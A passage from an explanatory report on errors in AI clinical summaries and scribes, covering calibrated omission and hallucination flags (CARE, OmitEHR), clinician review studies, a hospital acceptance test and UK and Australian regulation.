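| Consultation notes (ACI-Bench) | 52 | 13.7% | 29.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% |
| Radiology impressions (MIMIC-CXR) | 8 | 24.4% | 26.4% | 90.4% | 2.6% |
| Brief hospital courses (MIMIC-BHC) | 115 | 13.5% | 62.0% | 89.5% | 63.0% |
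| Discharge summaries (Priv-DS, private data) | 359 | 22.6% | 65.7% | 90.9% | 93.6% |
| Abstracts of biomedical articles (SumPubMed) | 169 | 7.7% | 72.2% | 92.1% | 55.9% |

Average risk stayed within the target for both errors on every task. Checking for additions took fairly little work. CARE flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences, or about two in a typical hospital course, and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Withholding every summary that seemed doubtful would have met the same target, but would have rejected 28% to 84% of the summaries.

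On the three tasks that condense the source most, omissions took 6.7 to 12.9 times as much reviewing as unsupported additions. CARE flagged 62% to 72% of the source, so the clinician would still have to read most of the record. For an average stay in the private dataset, that means reading 236 sentences, which would take about half an hour at the pace of the clinicians who later tried CARE (about 8 seconds per source sentence). About 19% of the flagged sentences in that dataset repeated something already on the list, so grouping the repeats would reduce the reading.

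The lists are long partly because the definition of an omission is broad. In 16 hospital courses that two clinicians also checked, GPT-5 counted 279 omissions, or about 17 per document, and the clinicians counted 264 and 259. The summaries averaged only about 17 sentences, so restoring every omission could double their length. The high number of omissions also explains why most documents still had at least one missing from the list, since a list that includes nine in ten of 17 omissions leaves out about two.

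Other ways of setting the thresholds show what each further omission costs. These are the results for hospital courses:

| How the thresholds were set | Source sentences to review | Omissions surfaced |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 on the calibration documents | 30.0 | 58.9% |
| Both fixed at 0.5 | 58.6 | 80.7% |
| CARE | 71.4 | 89.5% |
| Each calibrated separately, with half the permitted risk | 78.0 | 93.9% |

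If 17 omissions per document is typical, the shortest list contains about one omission for every three sentences. With a longer list, the clinician has to read roughly eight more sentences for each additional omission. How much risk to accept depends on the clinical use, but lowering an already low risk requires a lot of extra reading.

CARE surfaces fewer sentences when it has more labelled documents for calibration. On hospital courses, it surfaced 99 sentences with 25 documents, 79 with 100 and 71 with 350. The choice of judge has an even larger effect. When Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital could run locally, replaced GPT-5-mini, CARE met its target for additions by flagging every sentence of every summary, so the guarantee was valid but of no use to a reader.

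The low rate of flagged summary sentences may also be specific to Llama. CARE flagged 37% to 62% of the sentences in consultation notes and hospital courses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, compared with about 14% of the sentences in Llama's. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the other models' summaries contained more sentences that the judge rated as only partly supported.

### What the labels leave uncertain

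The guarantees cover errors as GPT-5 defined them. GPT-5 agreed with clinicians on omissions in hospital courses nearly as well as clinicians agreed with each other (F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.85, respectively). It did worse on unsupported additions in consultation notes, finding only about half of the sentences clinicians marked.

Bedi and colleagues applied the thresholds to 46 documents and scored the results against the clinicians' labels. CARE flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians considered unsupported. On consultation notes, it missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so the thresholds met the target only by the first clinician's labels. There were only 15 of these notes, and most of them had also been used to set the thresholds.

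GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also share blind spots. Of the 19 additions that GPT-5 had missed in consultation notes, GPT-5-mini gave 7 a perfect support score. Another test simulated labelling errors in a dataset of private discharge summaries that no clinician had labelled. When those errors fell on sentences the judge had also wrongly accepted, the share of summaries with an unflagged addition rose from 12.8% to 27.1%.

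A hospital can avoid this dependence by calibrating on its own clinicians' labels. It should use its own documents in any case, since the guarantees apply only to documents like those in the calibration set. Even with suitable labels, the guarantees hold only on average, so the risk could be higher for one group of patients.

### What clinicians did with the flags

Three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed 25 documents each. CARE's flags appeared in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random. The clinicians highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summary and then edited the summary.

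| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or surfaced by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% counts an omission as covered if CARE surfaced it, even if the clinician ignored it. Coverage by the clinicians' own highlights rose by about ten percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 points both with and without flags, as measured by GPT-5. The flags therefore showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no evidence that they made the final summaries more complete.

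The results for additions were similar. With CARE, clinicians corrected 51% of the unsupported sentences it had flagged and 58% of those it had not flagged. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and so relied less on the annotations.

GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of the sentences CARE surfaced as omissions, but the clinicians highlighted 52.2% of the surfaced sentences, so many of the apparent false alarms may have been worth reading. The clinicians may also have highlighted some sentences because CARE flagged them. The flags came from an earlier version of CARE and included about 25 source sentences per review, so the study does not test the longer lists in the table of five tasks.

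Better drafts may not shorten the review either. In a pilot in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the text in AI-drafted reports but saved no time, because they still had to verify everything. Flags would save time only if clinicians could safely skip unmarked sentences, but with a 15% target, up to about one summary in seven could still contain an unmarked addition.

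### Learning what clinicians include

CARE uses a language model to rate the importance of every source sentence. For the longest records, this step cost about $0.72 of the $0.87 spent per document. OmitEHR, the detector built by Lin and colleagues, instead uses a small model that learns from salience labels the researchers had drawn from clinicians' own hospital courses. The model estimates each sentence's salience from its wording, its position, how often it recurs and the rest of the record. The researchers trained it on 3,500 of the 5,000 admissions and kept the rest for development and testing.

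For a new summary, OmitEHR ranks the source sentences by salience and keeps the top 100. A language model checks whether the summary covers each one, and OmitEHR lists any missing ones as possible omissions. This took about 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. A pipeline that used a language model to judge the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much.

Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the results for 25 hospital courses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged the ten highest-ranked candidates from each pipeline without knowing which pipeline had produced them.

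| Candidates reviewed per summary | OmitEHR, confirmed by either clinician | Comparison, confirmed by either | OmitEHR, confirmed by both | Comparison, confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 44.0% | 29.3% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 38.4% | 31.2% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 6.8% |

OmitEHR had no clear advantage for the first candidate but was much better over ten candidates. At least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary from its list, compared with 3.3 from the other list. The difference between 56.4% and 28.4% shows how often clinicians disagree about what belongs in a summary. Clinicians usually rejected a candidate because it was unimportant, rather than because the summary already covered it.

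These percentages measure the precision of the flags but not the share of all omissions that OmitEHR found, because the clinicians did not search the full records. The list of ten candidates they saw for each summary was probably incomplete, because OmitEHR produced about 25 per summary and the clinicians still confirmed about half of those ranked sixth to tenth.

The limit of 100 sentences also restricts recall, because the clinician never sees an omission outside the top 100. On the test admissions, the top 100 contained 52% of the salient sentences, the top 200 contained 76% and the top 400 contained 92%. These percentages don't measure recall of omissions, since many salient sentences repeat one another or are already in the summary. Raising the limit would find more omissions, but it would also require more coverage checks and probably produce a longer list.

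The comparison also calls for caution because a language model wrote a short background note for every candidate, which may have influenced the clinicians. The candidates included no known non-omissions, so there was no test of how readily the clinicians would confirm one. On the 300 sentences that clinicians had sorted by hand, OmitEHR and the language model ranked salience about equally well. OmitEHR learns from past summaries, so it could also learn to ignore facts that clinicians habitually leave out by mistake.

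The comparison pipeline scored importance much as CARE does but did not use CARE's calibrated thresholds, so the review does not show whether CARE or OmitEHR is better. The two could be combined by replacing CARE's importance score with OmitEHR's salience. This might shorten the lists for long records, but neither team has tested it.

### Sending the flags back to the model

Lin and colleagues suggest giving the possible omissions to the summariser so that it can revise the draft, but they did not test this. Based on their review, if the model added all ten possible omissions, the average summary would gain 5.6 facts that at least one clinician wanted and 4.4 that neither clinician wanted. Recall would rise, but relevance precision could fall.

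Even when an AI draft omits something, clinicians may not want it restored. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for those six cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the item missing from the AI draft.

There is some evidence that rewriting can restore important facts. *Accurate discharge summary generation using fine tuned large language models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had a model compare its summary with each part of the patient's data and add whatever was missing, for up to three rounds. In one example, the first draft left out the patient's thyroid cancer and levothyroxine. The first round added the cancer and the second added the drug.

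With Qwen2-7B, summaries produced by this method were rated 4.9 out of 5 for completeness and 4.7 for accuracy, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 for ordinary prompting. Most of the benefit came in the first round. Physicians found a minor factual inconsistency in about 6% of 200 generated summaries, but Li and colleagues give no figure for the drafts before revision, so it is unclear whether revision increased or reduced unsupported additions. All the patients came from one thyroid surgery department, where the summaries follow a fairly regular pattern.

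Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, counted both kinds of error in a loop that sends missing facts and unsupported claims back together for a rewrite. Over up to five rounds, the completeness of a small model's notes for 250 synthetic consultations rose by 12.7 percentage points and critical hallucinations fell from 26 to 6, so rewriting can reduce both kinds of error. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both supplied the feedback and scored the results, which may have favoured notes that suited its own standards. The notes also became less like the reference notes, partly because the completeness check rewarded lists of facts that the reference notes did not contain.

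Rewriting also damaged correct parts of the note. When the small model added a missing fact to one section, it sometimes copied the plan into the assessment. Telling it to preserve the other sections did not work well enough, so the researchers' software replaced only the sections with flagged errors.

Feedback about additions can help too, if it comes from a separate detector. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, revising drafts with a detector's flags reduced unsupported or contradicted statements from 29 to 22, even without further training. When the model revised them without a detector, the count was 31. The evaluation did not cover omissions, so some of the improvement could have come from deleting useful content.

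TORTUS's automatic deletions carry the same risk. To limit it, *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving the model feedback on support, completeness and conciseness together, and training it to question feedback that seems wrong.

Wrong feedback can introduce new errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 160 claims that an automatic checker had rejected. Only 59 were true hallucinations. The correction step fixed 38 of them, but it also made 15 correct claims wrong. The task was answering questions from guidelines, so the rates may differ for summaries, but a summariser that changes every flagged claim could also make correct claims wrong.

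It would be safer for the model to show each proposed change beside the source sentence and let the clinician accept or reject it. Copying the relevant words from the record would be less likely to introduce unsupported information than rewriting the paragraph, though the clinician would still need to check that an old finding or plan was current. The software could then check that the record supports any accepted text, since fixing an omission adds a new claim.

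## Choosing and testing a balance for a clinical use

A summariser still makes some errors after its developers have improved the prompt and training and added review flags, so a hospital has to decide which mix of errors it can accept. Some people argue that the draft should include anything that might matter, because a reader can delete surplus text but cannot see what is missing. Others put more weight on making sure the record supports every statement, because an invented drug or plan looks like any other fact and someone may act on it. Which argument is stronger depends mostly on who reads the draft and what they can check.

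### Three kinds of reader

A clinician who was at the consultation can catch both omissions and unsupported additions from memory, because they know whether they examined the patient and whether anyone mentioned an allergy. Additions are easier to catch because the false sentence is in the draft for them to recognise, which favours recall. But the clinician has to read the draft carefully and soon after the consultation. A doctor who signs twenty notes at the end of the day may not remember which patient had the penicillin rash.

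A doctor who takes over a patient on a ward was not there for most of the stay, but can check the record if a claim in the summary seems odd, especially if the summary links to its source. To find an omission, they would have to read the notes the summary was supposed to save them from reading. This kind of handover is probably the best case for putting recall first, although readers seldom follow the links.

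Some readers, such as GPs who receive a hospital letter but cannot open the hospital's records, have only the summary. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two errors that such readers could not detect. One summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Because these readers cannot correct either type of error, the choice between recall and precision depends only on how often each type occurs and how much harm it does.

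Patients also read these documents and sometimes catch errors that professionals miss. In *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, describes a patient who recognised a wrong diagnosis in a summary because they worked in healthcare. The 44 stories it collected came from volunteers, so they cannot show how common such errors are. Patients are also not a dependable check. In a case that Stanciuc reports, a scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was wrongly told of nerve damage of the kind seen in multiple sclerosis, an error few patients would have known to question.

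The same note may be read by the clinician who signs it today, a colleague who opens it next month, and a specialist elsewhere who receives a copy of the plan. It therefore makes sense to set the balance between recall and precision section by section, for the reader least able to check that section.

### How well clinicians check drafts

The best direct evidence on checking comes from a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The researchers examined whether the physicians removed the errors before sending the replies.

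At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each flawed draft. On average, a physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. This counts against the recall-first position, because the physicians did not reliably find and delete false text. Omissions were not easy to spot either, since the physicians missed most of them. The study used only four flawed drafts, so the similar rates could also reflect which errors the researchers chose to plant. The physicians were answering written messages, and a doctor checking a note of their own consultation might do better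 because they could remember the conversation.

Clinicians left more than four in ten of the unsupported sentences uncorrected, even with Bedi and colleagues' calibrated flags. A hospital could plant errors in practice drafts, kept separate from live records, to measure how many its own staff leave uncorrected.

### Weighing two configurations

Two of the prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested make a useful worked example. Over 25 notes, Experiment 8 made 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, while Experiment 11 made 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Let H be the average harm of a major hallucination and M the average harm of a major omission. The total harm is

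Experiment 8: H + 10M

Experiment 11: 2H

Experiment 11 is better if 2H < H + 10M, where H is the harm from a major hallucination and M is the harm from a major omission. So a hospital should prefer Experiment 11 if it considers a major hallucination less than ten times as harmful as a major omission.

Minor errors raise the threshold slightly. Experiment 8 had 7 minor hallucinations and 74 minor omissions, compared with 1 and 54 for Experiment 11. If each minor error counts as one-twentieth of a major omission, the 26 extra minor errors in Experiment 8 are equivalent to 1.3 major omissions and raise the threshold from 10 to 11.3.

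Review by a clinician changes the threshold only if it catches one kind of error more often than the other. If a is the share of hallucinations that reviewers correct and m is the share of omissions, the threshold for major errors becomes

H ÷ M = 10 × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − a)

If reviewers correct a third of the hallucinations and a third of the omissions, the threshold is still 10. If they correct half of the hallucinations and none of the omissions, which is roughly the assumption behind the recall-first argument, it rises to 20. With the catch rates from the planted-error study, the threshold stays between about 9 and 11.

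Some unsupported additions could be more than ten times as harmful as some omissions. One invented emergency referral, for example, might well be worse than ten notes that fail to mention smoking. A ratio that high is harder to believe as an average, because every major omission could affect the patient's care. Asgari and colleagues' guidance for grading harm has five levels, from a brief upset for one patient to the deaths of several, but it gives no numbers for how much worse one level is than the next. A hospital has to supply those itself, and could do so by asking a panel of clinicians, for example, how many missed allergies would be as bad as one invented prescription.

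### What 25 notes leave open

The threshold of ten treats the counts as if they were true rates, but even a count of zero leaves a range of possible rates. If a share p of all notes contained a major omission, the probability of seeing none in 25 would be (1 − p)²⁵. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 11% of notes (one-sided 95% bound). This bound falls slowly as the sample grows, and each error found raises it.

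| Notes reviewed | Upper bound with no errors | With one note in error | With two notes in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Experiment 11's counts are compatible with true rates of 3 major omissions and 5 major hallucinations per 25 notes, if each rate is considered separately. If those were the true rates, and Experiment 8's counts matched its own true rates, the threshold would fall from 10 to 1.75, and a hospital that considered a major hallucination twice as bad as a major omission would choose Experiment 8. But the counts are also compatible with both prompts producing hallucinations at the same rate, in which case Experiment 11 is better whatever weights the hospital uses.

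Most of the uncertainty is about hallucinations. If the true rates were 4% and 8% of notes, a study would need about 550 consultations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few hospitals will run a study that large for every prompt, so they have good reason to concentrate on the errors that would do the most harm.

### An acceptance test

A hospital can test a new summariser, or a new version of an old one, in six steps. The order matters because people who have seen the results may be tempted to adjust the standard to fit those results.

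1. **List the required facts for each section.** Clinicians do this from the source, before anyone sees a draft. For medication, the list might include every drug discussed, with its dose and any change. For the plan, it might include each action, who will do it and when. The authors who wrote consultations for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* listed an average of about 24 facts for each one. A model can draft the list, but it may set a higher standard than clinicians would, so they should remove anything they would not want in the note.

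2. **Fix the review standard.** The reviewers need written rules on what counts as support, whether an inferred diagnosis is acceptable and what makes an error major, because a change of instruction alone can more than triple the share of notes with an error. They should also practise on the same examples. With a written severity rubric, two clinicians between them matched its grades exactly for 25 of 32 errors and were never more than one grade away.

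3. **Run the old and new versions on the same records.** Asgari and colleagues also recommend changing only one thing at a time, so that any difference has a clear cause. The records should include telephone calls, long stays and patients with strong accents or speech difficulties. Reviewers should not know which version wrote a draft. If clinicians currently write the summaries by hand, theirs should go through the same review.

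4. **Report omissions and unsupported additions separately, by severity, with intervals.** The share of notes with at least one major error is the easiest figure to interpret, because several errors in one confusing consultation count only once. The number of errors per note should appear beside it.

5. **Set separate limits for medication, allergies and the plan.** The new version passes only if the upper bound is below the limit. To show that fewer than 1% of notes contain an invented drug or dose, a hospital would need about 300 notes with none, or 500 with no more than one.

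6. **Repeat the test after every change to the model or prompt.** A fixed set of records makes the versions comparable, and some new records each time help to show whether developers have tuned the prompt to the old ones.

Medication, allergies and the plan should have their own limits because serious errors are common there. In the audit of three commercial scribes, the largest group of errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in the plan. Many of the false denials were also in the plan, where they contradicted what the clinician and patient had said. However, only 10% of major omissions were in the information and plan sections. A single limit for the whole note would therefore be too loose for some sections or too strict for others.

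For the second step, a hospital could start from an existing rating scale. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one with nine items, including separate scores for accuracy and thoroughness. Seven trained physicians used it on summaries of patients' earlier visits, and their ratings were highly consistent. As the source notes got longer, thoroughness scores fell and the raters disagreed more about them, so a test on short records could make a summariser look better than it is. But a five-point rating cannot show whether 1% of notes contain an invented dose, so the reviewers would still need to count errors.

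The median review took about ten minutes. At that pace, two reviewers who each checked two versions of 300 summaries would need 200 hours in total, and listing every error could take longer. It would take less time to review perhaps 50 notes in full and check only the medication, allergies and plan in the rest. The limits for those three sections would still be tested on the full sample, but the estimates for everything else would be rougher.

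### How one score can hide a harmful change

Suppose a hospital tests two versions on 200 consultations, each with 20 required facts. The numbers are invented.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions from the history | 90 | 50 |
| Omissions from medication, allergies or plan | 20 | 16 |
| Unsupported additions to the history | 10 | 12 |
| Unsupported additions to medication, allergies or plan | 4 | 20 |
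| All errors | 124 | 98 |
| F1 | 0.984 | 0.988 |

A supplier could honestly present the new version as an improvement, because it makes 21% fewer errors and has a higher F1. But it made 20 unsupported additions to the medication, allergies and plan, compared with 4 for the old version. If the two versions were equally prone to these errors, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

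Even with errors weighted by severity, the new version has the better total unless each of those additions counts for more than about 2.6 ordinary errors. A separate limit would catch the problem without anyone having to agree on that weight. The hospital might then keep the new version for the history and the old one for the plan, if the software allows it.

### What official bodies require and advise

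As of late 2026, many AI scribes can be sold in Great Britain without being regulated as medical devices. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), a product is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review. The same applies to drafting letters and discharge summaries from the existing record, and to suggesting clinical codes for conditions someone mentioned.

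A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests by itself. Even a scribe that only summarises becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", and a general disclaimer does not cancel such a claim. An occasional hallucinated diagnosis does not change a product's status, but the regulator expects makers to reduce known hazards through design before they rely on warnings. It names hallucination as one of these hazards but gives no similar warning about omissions. It also expects makers to reconsider a product's status whenever they change the product.

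NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone relies on it for care. Boards should make sure staff know the output may be wrong, and should consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Contracts should give the hospital the right to monitor performance and deal with problems, including when the supplier updates the AI model. A hospital would need that right to carry out the sixth step of the acceptance test.

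Products that are not medical devices still have to meet NHS safety requirements. In its longer guidance, NHS England tells organisations to complete the documents for the clinical safety standard DCB0160, including a hazard log and a monitoring plan. Suppliers have their own standard, DCB0129. NHS England also advises buyers to ask suppliers for evidence on error and omission rates, to audit notes regularly, and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It leaves each organisation to define its own measures of accuracy.

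NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any supplier, so being listed is not evidence of a low error rate.

Critics have objected to how heavily these arrangements rely on clinicians to catch errors. The Royal College of Physicians is concerned that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and trusts, and that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how their makers market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates fear the ruling depends on doctors to judge products they have not been trained to assess. The planted-error study supports their concern. But regulating every scribe as a device would not necessarily bring an outside check, because only devices in class IIa or above must be certified by an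 approved body, and a simple summariser might fall into class I.

Healthwatch England wants regulators to agree on consistent standards for AI scribes, including how staff must check a summary. In its poll of 4,039 adults, 69% said they would be more comfortable with a scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking its accuracy. Healthwatch England also says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes, which is another reason to test both in the same way.

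The rules for healthcare AI may soon change. On 10 September, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) set out recommendations for a new framework. They include a staged rollout of new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations.

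Australia's regulator examined 12 AI scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device, according to *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026). None of the suppliers had registered their product as a medical device, and they had relied on standard disclaimers instead.
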